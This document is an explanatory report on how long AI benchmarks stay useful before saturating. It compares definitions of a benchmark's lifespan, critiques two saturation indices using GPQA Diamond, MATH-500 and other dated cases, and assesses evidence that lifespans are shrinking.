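# Predicting How Long an AI Benchmark Will Last from the Properties of Its Test Set

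## What counts as the lifespan of a benchmark

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, called items, with a fixed scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Some benchmarks are multiple-choice exams in science or law, while others ask a model to repair faulty software and then run tests on the result. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and the scores inform regulation and decisions about which model to use. Most of the interest is in frontier models, the most capable models available at a given date.

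A benchmark's items stay fixed while models improve, so eventually the best models all score close to the highest achievable score, and the test no longer shows which of them is better. This is called saturation. Test builders would like to know in advance how long a benchmark will be useful, because a hard one can take months to build. The host of a podcast by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, said the cost can run to millions of dollars. But predicting when a benchmark's lifespan will end requires an agreed definition of the end, and several are currently in use.

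### How a benchmark produces a score

The simplest score is the share of items a model gets right. GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, is scored this way, so each right answer adds about half a percentage point. Every question has four options, so a model that answers at random gets about 25%, the guessing floor. Models do not always give the same answer, so testers often run the whole set several times and average the results.

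Scores also depend on who runs the test and how. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports 77.3% on GPQA Diamond for the company's o1 model. Vals AI, an independent testing company, lists the same model at 73.2% on its *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard page. Epoch AI measured Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 84.8%, with a standard error of 2.6 points, while Google's own figure is 86.4%. Much larger differences are possible. In *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a model that went from last place to first, from 58.2% to 83.9%, after they reworded the instructions. The old wording used a Chinese ordinal as a sample answer. The model copied that style throughout, and the scoring program, which expected A, B, C or D, marked its answers wrong.

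A benchmark's ceiling is the highest score reachable in practice. It is often below 100% because some items have a wrong answer key or no right answer at all. The usual example is MMLU, a broad exam of about 16,000 four-option questions. Thompson (2024), in *Mapping IQ, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA, HLE*, cites an expert review of 3,000 of these questions that found errors in over 9%, and puts the ceiling near 91%. Huang and colleagues withdrew 2,180 questions from their collection of Taiwanese national examinations, most of which depended on a figure missing from the text. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious.

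Models can score above these estimated ceilings. On a four-option question, a guess will match a wrong answer key one time in four, and a model that saw the key during training can match it every time. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 92.3% on MMLU, slightly above the supposed maximum. The best models now score above 95% on GPQA Diamond, well above Thompson's ceiling of about 80% for GPQA, although that estimate comes from the wider question set. An estimated ceiling is a useful warning that models may never gain the last few points, but it is a poor basis for predicting when a benchmark's life will end.

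### Four possible endpoints

A benchmark's lifespan is the time from its publication to its saturation, under a stated definition of saturation. At least four events can count as saturation.

The most intuitive end to a benchmark's lifespan is the day a model matches human experts. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 60 language benchmarks, does not use this definition because human baselines are often missing or different teams measure them in different ways. More importantly, a benchmark can still distinguish between models long after they have all overtaken people.

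One definition ends a benchmark's lifespan when a model first passes a fixed score, commonly 90%. This needs no human baseline, and anyone with a leaderboard can find the month it happened. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, give scores above 90% on MMLU as the reason for building a harder exam. The drawback is that a score of 90% leaves more to measure on some tests than on others. On a test with a ceiling of 91%, almost nothing is left, while on a clean test of several thousand items, the last ten points could distinguish models for a long time.

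Akhtar and colleagues prefer to say that a benchmark's lifespan ends when it can no longer separate the best models. They call a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the maximum. This criterion is the closest to a benchmark's purpose, but it is also the hardest to assign a date to, because it requires scores for several models from the same period and an estimate of the noise in those scores. They combine these in a saturation index that runs from 0 to 1.

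Finally, developers can stop including a benchmark in their reports. This is easy to see from the public record, but a company may choose the timing for its own reasons. It may keep reporting an easy test because customers recognise it, or drop a hard one because a rival does better on it.

### GPQA Diamond under each definition

David Rein and colleagues published GPQA in November 2023. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, scored about 39% and experts with or working towards a PhD about 65%. The four definitions give the Diamond subset these lifespans:

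| Endpoint | Event | Date | Months after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching human experts | o1 outscores PhD holders recruited by OpenAI | September 2024 | 10 |
| Passing 90% | Gemini 3 Pro scores 91.7% | November 2025 | 24 |
| Losing the power to separate the best models | Leading scores close to within three questions | Between late 2025 and September 2026 | 24 to 34 |
| Dropping out of developers' reports | Anthropic announces that it will stop reporting the test | June 2026 | 31 |

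The expert date depends on which experts took the test and which questions they answered. The 65% expert score is for the wider GPQA set. PhD holders whom OpenAI recruited scored just under 70% on Diamond, according to a news report that Human Progress quotes. o1 beat both scores in September 2024. If a stronger panel had scored 80%, the date would have moved to early 2025, by which time o1's successor, o3, had reached 87.7%.

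On Vals AI's board, Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, is the earliest model to score above 90%. The measured lifespan depends on the threshold chosen, since o3 reached 80% about a year before Gemini 3.1 Pro became the first model to reach 95%, in February 2026.

The 90% date agrees with the judgement of Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team. Burnham argued on the Epoch AI podcast that GPQA was "only really saturated in winter of 2025, two years later". It impressed him that GPQA lasted this long, because it predates reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When o1 arrived, scores jumped and some supposedly hard mathematics benchmarks were saturated at once, but GPQA scores could still rise. Burnham links GPQA's long life to the effort behind it, since several experts reviewed each question and tried out each other's.

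It is harder to say when GPQA stopped separating the leading models. Gemini 3 Pro scored five points higher than GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in the same month. That gap is ten of the test's 198 questions, which is near the edge of what chance could produce, so one could argue that the test was already failing to separate the leaders in November 2025. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?*, a newsletter from May 2026, calls GPQA "clearly saturated". By 1 September 2026 the test clearly no longer separated the leaders. The top five models on Vals AI's board ranged from 95.5% down to 93.9%, a difference of three questions, and sampling error on a single score at that level is about 1.5 points, about as large as the whole spread.

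Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported a GPQA Diamond score of 94.1% for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. It called the test saturated and said it would "stop reporting the performance of future models on it" (quoted in Thompson). Vals AI, an independent tester, has also stopped running the test on new models. But Artificial Analysis, another independent tester, lists it on its *All evaluations* page, so even the date when reporting stops depends on whose reports one reads.

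The claims that GPQA lasted ten months and that it lasted more than two and a half years can therefore both be correct, because they use different definitions of lifespan. Comparisons across benchmarks have to use the same definition, or the differences between definitions will outweigh the differences between tests.

### Plateaus that end

The best models' scores can also become statistically indistinguishable while the models still get many items wrong, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. Saturation on a fixed test is normally permanent, but stagnation may be temporary, and how it ends depends on why the scores bunched together.

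Scores may bunch together because current models share a limitation that a new training method later removes. GPQA Diamond came close to being an example. On Vals AI's board, the leading 2024 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI that had no special training in reasoning all scored between 50% and 60%, and a test of 198 questions can barely distinguish scores that close. Someone who looked only at the bunching might have concluded that the test was no longer useful. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to teach o1 to reason before answering, and o1 scored 77.3%, compared with 50.6% for GPT-4o in the same report. The test remained useful for another year or more.

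Faulty items can hold scores down too. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 software repairs. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions. Such a plateau may look like a ceiling, but it should end when someone repairs the tests. It could also end for a worse reason, if models absorb enough of the source material in training to reproduce exactly what the faulty tests expect. Anthropic reported a score of 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified in June 2026, so whatever had held scores down there was temporary.

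It is often hard to tell which state a benchmark is in. Akhtar and colleagues concede that good estimates of noise and of the ceiling are rare, and their own method uses the highest score so far in place of the ceiling. With this method, models stuck at 30% look much like models that have reached the true ceiling at 95%.

### How long a stated difficulty stays true

Researchers who publish a benchmark usually describe how hard it is, for example by reporting that current models score around 50%. That description also has a lifespan, and Huang and colleagues measured one in October 2026. Their OpenTWBench suite includes a set of four-option questions about everyday life in Taiwan, such as food, transit rules and public figures. They gave 2,665 questions to a pool of seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and kept the 1,696 that at least one model got wrong. The pool scored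 between 46.9% and 74.6% on these, which was the intended range of difficulty. The researchers froze the pool on 24 August 2026.

By 14 October, Huang and colleagues' public leaderboard had 108 models. Only 29 were inside the band, 22 were above it, and the best scored 91.6%. They put the band's life, which they call the calibration lifetime, at about six weeks. The discriminative lifetime, meaning how long the test separates models, had not run out, because scores still spread over 91 points.

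The six-week figure probably overstates how fast AI progressed, because the pool contained no closed frontier models. In one check, Huang and colleagues chose the questions using all but one of the pool's models, then tested the one left out. Their strongest model, Mistral-Large, scored 75.4% when left out, slightly above the top of the band, so a strong model from outside the pool might have exceeded the band on the first day. The 91-point spread runs from the best model to models that scored zero, some of which failed to write answers in the required format. Among models that all followed the format, the spread was 66 points. Saturation depends only on the top models, and eight models scored between 85% and 91.6%. With 1,696 questions, the sampling error at those scores is under one point, so a gap of more than two points between two of these models is still meaningful.

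GPQA had the same two lifetimes, but they were longer. The claim that experts beat the best model by 26 points was fair in November 2023 and false ten months later, but the test could still be used to rank models long after that.

### Benchmarks that have not finished

Many benchmarks have not saturated yet, so we know only that their lifespans will exceed their current ages. Statisticians call this censoring, and it distorts averages.

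With a score of 90% as the endpoint, GPQA Diamond had reached the end of its lifespan by June 2026, after 24 months. Two other benchmarks had not. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions first released in January 2025, was 17 months old, and the best score in Anthropic's comparison was about 65%. SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified from September 2025, was nine months old and stood at 80.3%. Counting these two ages as lifespans gives an average of just under 17 months across the three benchmarks, which is too low because two of them had not yet reached the endpoint. Leaving out the unfinished benchmarks gives 24 months, based on a single case. Leaving them out does more harm in a larger collection, because it excludes the benchmarks that last longest. The sound approach is to record the two unfinished lifespans as "more than 17 months" and "more than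 nine months" and to use methods that accept such entries.

Thompson cites an estimate by FutureHouse, a research non-profit, that published research contradicts about 29% of the answers in Humanity's Last Exam. If that is even roughly right, a model that answers correctly may never reach 90%, and under this definition the benchmark's lifespan would never end.

### When saturation is good news

Saturation is sometimes a success, although the word "lifespan" makes it sound like a failure. Akhtar and colleagues note that when the best models all reach the ceiling of a valid test, they may simply have mastered the skill it measures. Saturation is a problem when scores converge because the test is too small or too shallow to measure real differences between models. In the Epoch AI discussion, Burnham goes further and defends even a benchmark that models saturate on the day of its release, because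 it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number.

How much a high score shows about a model depends on how much the items cover. Burnham is fairly sure that models with high GPQA scores can answer other questions of the same kind, but such scores don't establish that a model can do a scientist's job. When OpenAI announced that o1 had beaten its PhD holders on GPQA, it explained that the model was better at some problems a PhD would be expected to solve, not that it was more capable than a PhD in every respect.

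## Measuring saturation from a leaderboard

To compare saturation across dozens of benchmarks, researchers have to measure it the same way on each. For most benchmarks, the only public data is a leaderboard, a list of models with their scores. Akhtar and colleagues designed their saturation index to work from such a list. A value near 1 means the best models are almost tied. The index is useful for ranking benchmarks by how close their top scores are, but labels based on it, such as "high saturation", depend heavily on one debatable setting.

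### From five scores to one number

The formula uses only two scores from the leaderboard, the best ($s_1$) and the fifth best ($s_5$), both written as fractions. It shows whether the gap between them is large compared with what chance could produce.

A model's score depends partly on chance, because a benchmark's items are a sample of the questions its builders could have asked, and a different sample would give a slightly different score. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, which is $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$ for a model that gets a fraction $s$ of $n$ independent items right. It shrinks as the test gets longer and is largest when the model gets half the items right.

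Akhtar and colleagues make one change to this textbook formula. They replace $n$ with an effective size of $n^{0.5}$, the square root of the number of items, so that the index does not depend too strongly on test size. A test of 500 items then counts as a test of about 22, and a test of 10,000 items counts as a test of 100. The standard error of the gap combines the errors of the two scores:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)}{n^{0.5}} + \frac{s_5(1-s_5)}{n^{0.5}}}$$

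Dividing the gap by this error gives $R$, and the index follows from $R$:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}, \qquad \text{index} = \exp(-R^2)$$

A tie gives an index of 1, a gap of one standard error gives 0.37, and a gap of two standard errors gives 0.02. The index has five bands, and Akhtar and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated if it falls in the top two. The last column of the table below shows the gap sizes that correspond to each band.

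| Band | Index | Gap in standard errors ($R$) |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0.9 or more | Up to 0.32 |
| High | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.32 to 0.60 |
| Moderate | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.60 to 1.10 |
| Low | 0.01 to 0.3 | 1.10 to 2.15 |
| Very low | Below 0.01 | Over 2.15 |

### MATH-500 with two sample sizes

MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. In Akhtar and colleagues' data, OpenAI's o3 leads with 99.2%, followed by Grok 4 with 99.0% and DeepSeek R1 with 98.3%. GLM-4.5 and Claude Opus 4 share fourth place with 98.2%. The top five models are within one percentage point of each other, or five questions.

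For o3, $s(1-s)$ is 0.992 × 0.008, or 0.0079. For the fifth model, it is 0.982 × 0.018, or 0.0177. Dividing their sum, 0.0256, by the effective size of 22.4 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0338, or about 3.4 points. The one-point gap is therefore 0.2955 standard errors, and the index is 0.92, in the "very high" band. This seems right, since few people would choose between o3 and Claude Opus 4 based on five questions.

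If the calculation uses all 500 questions, the standard error falls to about 0.0072, $R$ rises to about 1.40, and the index drops to about 0.14. MATH-500 then has "low" saturation, although the scores and questions are the same.

The "low" label is misleading. The gap of 1.40 standard errors is below 1.96, the conventional threshold for statistical significance, so the five models are statistically indistinguishable. If five models had the same ability and independent errors, chance would put the best about 1.6 standard errors ahead of the fifth on average. That gives an index of about 0.07, which is also "low". To reach "very high" with the full sample size, the top five models on MATH-500 would have to finish within about one question of each other. The bands only make sense with the reduced sample size, so they are not a general scale of saturation.

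### What the index can rank and what it cannot label

Akhtar and colleagues publish the same calculation for four other benchmarks. The last column of the table below repeats it with the full number of items, $n$. Using the full number raises the index to the power of $\sqrt{n}$, so MATH-500's 0.92 becomes 0.92 to the power of about 22.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth, in points | Index as published | Index with full size |
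|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 (high) | Below 0.001 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 (moderate) | Below 0.001 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 (low) | Below 0.001 (very low) |

All five benchmarks change band, but their order stays the same. Five are too few to show that the order would hold across all 60 benchmarks, but they show how much the bands depend on the sample size.

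Using an effective sample size smaller than the number of items is a crude way to allow for two problems. Items are often related, such as when several questions are about the same passage, so 500 items may carry less information than 500 independent ones. Leaderboard scores also contain noise unrelated to the choice of items. For example, two testers got scores four points apart for o1 on GPQA Diamond.

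It also reduces the effect of errors in the data. Akhtar and colleagues' example data gives GPQA Diamond 564 questions, although it has 198. For the five GPQA Diamond scores they list, their formula gives an index of 0.80 with the wrong count and 0.88 with the right one, both in the "high" band. If the formula used the full size, the same error would have moved the benchmark from "low" to "very low".

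But the square root was chosen for convenience, and it can give implausible results. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions, the first and fifth models are 11.4 points apart. That gap is almost nine standard errors if all 2,500 questions are counted, far more than chance could explain. If the square root, 50, is used instead, the gap is only 1.23 standard errors, so the significance test that Akhtar and colleagues give with the index would class the top five models as statistically similar.

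The index therefore seems reasonable for comparisons such as "the leaders are closer together on LiveCodeBench than on Humanity's Last Exam, relative to the noise". The ranking is less secure for tests of very different lengths, because taking the square root of the test size shrinks long tests much more than short ones. The index does not support claims that a particular benchmark, or a particular share of benchmarks, is saturated. The count of 29 saturated benchmarks out of 60 depends on the square root. If the index used the full test size, a 500-item benchmark would stay above the 0.7 cut-off only if its published index were at least 0.984.

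### Bunching below the ceiling

The formula measures how close together the top models are, but not how close they are to the ceiling. Because Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as the ceiling, the leading model is always at the ceiling, and a benchmark on which scores have stagnated counts as saturated.

LiveBench, for example, has the highest index in the table, but its best models score only about 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues describe as probable stagnation. Scores can still rise after a plateau. On GPQA Diamond, the best of the five scores in their data was 87.7%, and an index of 0.80 or 0.88 would have put the test in the saturated group, yet later models passed 95%. In their conference slides, Akhtar and colleagues cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles, as another plateau that ended after a breakthrough in how models work.

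For the same gap between models, the formula even gives a higher saturation value when scores are near 50% than when they are near the ceiling, although the test then has far more left to measure. This happens because the standard error is largest near 50%, so the gap is smaller relative to it. On a 500-item test, a one-point gap gives an index of 0.92 when the models score around 99%, as on MATH-500, but over 0.99 when they score around 50%.

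This makes it risky to treat a high index at a low score as proof of a permanent limit. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) plotted the index against the best score for benchmarks in mathematics, coding, question answering and writing. The mathematics benchmarks with high saturation all had near-perfect top scores. Most writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum, and all but one showed high saturation. Two question-answering sets, Natural Questions and QuAC, also showed high saturation.

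Majumdar argues that some tasks limit how high any model can score. If the best answer depends on a reader's taste and the prompt does not reveal it, even a perfect model cannalways give the answer the scorer wants. This is plausible for writing, and it fits the contrast with mathematics, where a program can check the answer exactly. But the plot is weak evidence for it, because a snapshot of bunched scores looks the same whether the limit comes from the task or from current models. The formula also raises the index for middling scores, and its error estimate is meant for simple accuracy. Akhtar and colleagues warn that scores given by a judge, which are common for writing, need a different estimate.

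Majumdar's plot suggests an easy improvement, which is to report the best score next to the index. Readers can then at least see that LiveBench and MATH-500 are in different situations, even without knowing either benchmark's ceiling.

### Leaderboards that stop moving

The index is out of date whenever the leaderboard is. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no reported MMLU or MATH-500 scores for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and other frontier models. MATH-500's top five may therefore stay the same, which would keep its index at 0.92 regardless of what newer models can do. This hardly matters for a test where the best model misses four questions, but it would matter more for a benchmark that developers abandoned during a plateau, because the leaderboard would not show any later improvement.

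A benchmark can also have several leaderboards with different test conditions. Akhtar and colleagues chose among them by visibility, recency and whether someone had verified the results, and they acknowledge that inconsistencies remain. Since the index uses only the first and fifth scores, one missing model or one test setup that inflates a score can change it. Adding three near-identical versions of the leading model would raise the index without any change in the benchmark.

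Measures that use more of the leaderboard have their own problems. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), an analysis of 39 models on 14 benchmarks, uses the 90% threshold but also defines a benchmark's power to separate models as the standard deviation of scores among models from about the same time. The benchmark is saturated when this standard deviation falls towards zero. Unlike the saturation index, this measure uses every model in the period, so no single score determines it. But a few weak new models can keep the spread wide after the leaders have converged. On a short test, the spread may also never get close to zero, because sampling error alone scatters scores by a point or two.

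### The Benchmark Health Index

*Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) measures how much room is left above the models' scores instead of how close together the leaders are. The first version, published in February 2026 by a team from Alibaba and Skylenage, covered 106 benchmarks and 91 models. The figures below come from an expanded version with 158 benchmarks and 117 models. The index gives roughly equal weight to three things: how well a benchmark spreads models out, how much room it has left, and how widely the developers of strong models report it.

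The component that measures remaining room, called anti-saturation, is mostly a weighted average. It is 1 minus the average score on the benchmark, with more capable models given more weight. Suppose a strong model with a weight of 0.8 scores 90% and a weak one with a weight of 0.4 scores 50%. The plain average is 70%, but the weighted average is 77%, so the benchmark's anti-saturation is 0.23 instead of 0.30.

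A model's weight depends mainly on how often it beats other models on all the other benchmarks. Leaving out the benchmark being measured prevents circularity, where a high score on it makes a model look strong and the model's strength then makes the benchmark look easy. Zhu and colleagues checked the effect of the weights by lowering scores by 30 points on the ten benchmarks with the least resistance. Lowering the scores of the strongest tenth of models moved the anti-saturation value by about 0.09, compared with 0.03 for the weakest tenth.

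Resistance makes up 80% of the anti-saturation value, and a projection makes up the other 20%. For the projection, Zhu and colleagues fit a straight line to a benchmark's scores over time, extend the current average by 30 days along that line, and calculate how much room for improvement would be left. If the line slopes downwards, usually because weaker models have joined the leaderboard, they use the resistance value in place of the projection.

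The projection can give odd results. For Humanity's Last Exam, the resistance is 0.62 but the projected room 30 days later is higher, at 0.67, because the projection starts from the plain average, which weak models pull down, while the resistance uses a weighted average. For Claw-Eval, a test of AI agents, the projected room falls from 0.33 to 0.03 in a month, based on a line fitted to only three models.

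Zhu and colleagues report that the final ranking hardly changes when the projection covers 20 or 40 days instead of 30, with rank correlations above 0.999. But the projection contributes only about 7% of the total index, so almost any projection would leave the ranking intact, and this stability is not evidence that the projection is accurate. They describe the projection as a near-term warning and caution that a new training method can saturate a benchmark abruptly, which a linear projection would miss.

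The two indices disagree about whether MATH-500 or LiveBench is more saturated. In the Benchmark Health Index, MATH-500 has an anti-saturation value of 0.07 and LiveBench has 0.26, so LiveBench has more room left, but the saturation index rates LiveBench as more saturated. They disagree because Akhtar and colleagues set the ceiling at the best score so far, while Zhu and colleagues set it at 100%. Faulty items therefore count as room for improvement in the Benchmark Health Index, which could make Humanity's Last Exam look much healthier than it is if a large share of its answers are wrong. For scores without a natural maximum, such as ratings, Zhu and colleagues set the ceiling 25% above the best result, so the leader always has a fifth of the scale left.

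To validate the index, Zhu and colleagues compared seven benchmarks that are widely regarded as saturated, including MMLU and the school mathematics set GSM8K, with five that developers still use for frontier models. The saturated group averaged 0.225 and the frontier group 0.605, with no overlap. They call this "face validity", which is fair because the test is easy to pass. Every benchmark is a clear case, and continued use by developers both helps define the frontier group and counts towards the index.

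Benchmarks between those extremes are harder to place. GPQA Diamond ranks 13th of the 158 and AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American school mathematics contest, ranks 16th, although their weighted average scores are already 84% and 89%. Their wide use raises their rank. The anti-saturation value is more informative about lifespan than the overall index, since a popular test can saturate while its overall index is still good.

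## How long benchmarks have lasted so far

If a benchmark's life ends when scores pass 90%, well-known language benchmarks of the 2020s seem to have lasted roughly one to three years. This range comes from a handful of dated cases and expert estimates, because nobody appears to have measured lifespans across a large and representative set of benchmarks. Only weak evidence supports the view, held by many researchers, that lifespans are shrinking from years to months. The main weakness is that any recent benchmark that has already saturated must have been short-lived.

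### Vision and language benchmarks up to 2022

The largest survey is now mostly of historical interest. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) collected results dating back to 2008 from the public repository Papers With Code, covering 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. They traced how each benchmark's record score rose over time, then used a neural network to group similar curves into three patterns.

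| Pattern | Example | Trajectories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous growth | ImageNet (recognising objects in photos) | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then a plateau | UCF101 (recognising actions in videos) | 378 | 35% |
| Plateau, then a burst | PROTEINS (classifying proteins) | 241 | 22% |

These 1,079 trajectories come from 654 benchmarks, about a sixth of the collection. Some benchmarks have several trajectories because researchers score them in more than one way. Each trajectory had to include at least five record scores spread over at least a year. About half of all the benchmarks had results from fewer than three dates, so the patterns describe a minority of popular benchmarks. The one-year minimum also excludes any benchmark that a strong model solved within a few months of publication, which is a serious gap for studying short lifespans.

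Ott and colleagues could not measure how close a score was to the ceiling, because nobody had established the ceilings of thousands of benchmarks. Instead, they expressed each improvement as a share of the total gain so far:

$$r_i = \frac{R_i - R_{i-1}}{M - A}$$

Here $R_i$ is the new record, $R_{i-1}$ is the previous one, $A$ is the first result and $M$ is the last. A record that rises from 40% to 50% to 60% gets two steps of 0.5, and so does one that rises from 96% to 97% to 98%, even though scores can still improve by 40 points on the first benchmark and by only 2 on the second. The plateau group therefore mixes saturated benchmarks with stagnant ones and with ones that researchers had stopped working on.

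Missing data could create false plateaus as well. To check the coverage of Papers With Code, Ott and colleagues read a sample of 365 papers that cited 20 of the datasets, and found 14 with record results missing from the repository. From this they estimated that the repository held about a third of all record results, but with only 14 such papers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

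The number of benchmarks in each pattern also depends on when the data end, since a benchmark that had plateaued in 2021 may have had a burst in 2023. The survey does show that many benchmarks flattened early and that bursts after a plateau were common even before the current generation of models, but it doesn't give a typical lifespan in months.

### Estimates and dates for newer benchmarks

Epoch AI says that benchmarks saturate in one to three years, but it does not define saturation or show how it arrived at that range. It gives this as the reason for its Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into a single scale. Its data on individual tests do suggest that models can go from near the bottom of a benchmark to near the top in about that time. On OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for an American school mathematics contest, the best score in the data was 1% in March 2023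 (GPT-4), 10% in July 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B) and 91% in August 2025 (GPT-5). The climb took 29 months, but nine-tenths of it happened in the last 12 or 13, so the test would have looked very durable halfway through.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, gives two different estimates of how long benchmarks last. In the highlights of its chapter on technical performance, it warns that tests "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". A few pages later, it estimates that harder tests often remain useful for only a few years. The example next to the first claim is Humanity's Last Exam, on which frontier models gained 30 percentage points in a year. That is fast, but the best score was still well short of 90% after 17 months. The estimate of a few years fits the cases with known dates better.

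The table below gives the time from release to a 90% score for six benchmarks. Some entries are ranges because only the year of release is certain. Others are upper limits because a model earlier than the one listed may have passed 90%.

| Benchmark | Released | Score | Months from release to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 2021 | 92% (GPT-4, March 2023) | 14 to 26 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 2021 | 99.2% on a 500-problem subset (o3, April 2025) | 51 or fewer |
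| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 91.7% (Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025) | 24 |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 95.5% (Anthropic's report, June 2026) | 22 or fewer |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | About 65% (June 2026) | More than 17 |
| SWE-bench Pro | September 2025 | 80.3% (June 2026) | More than 9 |

GSM8K, GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified fit within Epoch AI's three-year limit. MATH may have lasted longer. Six benchmarks are far too few to estimate an average, and these six are a poor sample because they were chosen for being famous.

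Even the date when a benchmark's top score reached 90% can be hard to establish. In the AI Index, performance on SWE-bench Verified rises from about 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025, which seems to put the 90% mark in 2025. But the chart counts human performance as 100%, so these figures may not be test scores, and elsewhere the chapter gives GPT-5.1, from November 2025, a score of about 76%. The website Live in the Future repeats the near-100% figure as if it were a test score, then gives the leading model's score as 87.6% in April 2026.

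The 90% threshold can also be too high for some tests. OSWorld tests whether AI agents can carry out tasks on a computer. Stanford HAI reports a best score of 66.3%, within six points of human performance. People therefore score about 72%, so a model could overtake them long before it reached 90%.

The test setup matters even more for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that an agent has to work out without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, gives two scores for the model in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a setup that also preserved its reasoning between requests. By the 90% definition, ARC-AGI-3 reached the end of its lifespan that month if the second setup counts, but with the standard setup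 the score was still far below 90%.

Another problem is that developers revise their benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine tests in the company's main index, four of which have an earlier version among the company's legacy tests. For example, Terminal-Bench 4.0 has replaced version 2.1, and HLE-Diamond has replaced the original Humanity's Last Exam. An analyst who treats each version as a new benchmark will find several short lifespans instead of one long one. If developers now revise their tests more often, lifespans will seem to shrink even if the tests saturate no faster. And if testers stop running the original Humanity's Last Exam, they may never record a model passing 90% on it.

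### Growth curves for five benchmarks

A more ambitious approach is to fit a curve to a benchmark's record scores and use it to estimate their upper limit. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, by David Krakauer, does this for five benchmarks, with data up to December 2025. For each benchmark, it compares a straight line with two S-shaped curves, the logistic and the Gompertz, which rise slowly, then quickly, then level off. The logistic curve is symmetrical, while the Gompertz curve levels off more gradually than it rises.

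Krakauer chose between the curves with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Lower values are better, and a difference of less than about two is usually little reason to prefer one curve. The table below shows the difference in AIC between the best curve and the second best.

| Benchmark | Record scores | Best curve | AIC lead over the next best | Fitted upper limit |
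|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | Logistic | 0.2 | 94% |
| GSM8K | 10 | Straight line | 0.8 | None |
| MATH | 9 | Straight line | 7.5 | None |
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 10 | Gompertz | 1.1 | 104% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | Logistic | 0.1 | 92% |

MATH is the only benchmark for which one model clearly fits best. That model is a straight line, which cannot continue for long because it would pass 100%. For GPQA Diamond, the data rule out a straight line by about 13 points of AIC, but they don't show which of the two S-shaped curves fits better. This is unsurprising, since each S-shaped curve has four adjustable parameters and Krakauer had only seven to ten scores per benchmark.

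The fitted limits are no more reliable. The limit for HumanEval is 104%, which no model can score. The 92% limit for GPQA Diamond was plausible at the end of 2025, but Gemini 3.1 Pro exceeded it two months later. Curves like these describe past scores reasonably well, but a few points near the top of a curve aren't enough to predict where it will level off.

Krakauer's data are more useful for showing how much faster scores rise on some benchmarks than on others. MMLU scores rose by about 9 points a year and MATH scores by about 34, based on straight-line fits to all the models with scores, not only the record holders. At those rates, a 50-point gain would take five and a half years on MMLU and 18 months on MATH. The comparison is rough because the rate depends on which models are in the sample and how high they scored at the start. Still, a range as broad as one to three years may reflect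 real differences between benchmarks as well as poor data.

### Are lifespans getting shorter?

MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and ImageNet are famous partly because they lasted. Few people remember the image benchmarks that researchers solved or abandoned within a year. This weakens the common view, stated in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), that early image benchmarks such as MNIST and ImageNet drove progress for years but the cycle now takes months.

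*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) has more data, but it doesn't show whether benchmark lifespans have changed either. It covers 52 benchmarks and counts one as surpassed when any model family scores at least 80%. By that standard, models had surpassed 27 of them. The paper concludes that models had surpassed nearly all benchmarks from before 2025, "indicating rapid saturation", but by its own figures the share was at most 73%. Of the 25 unsolved benchmarks, 60% date from 2025, which leaves ten from earlier years. Even if all 27 surpassed benchmarks were from before 2025, that would be 27 out of 37. Older benchmarks have also had more time to saturate, so more of them would have been surpassed even if lifespans had never changed.

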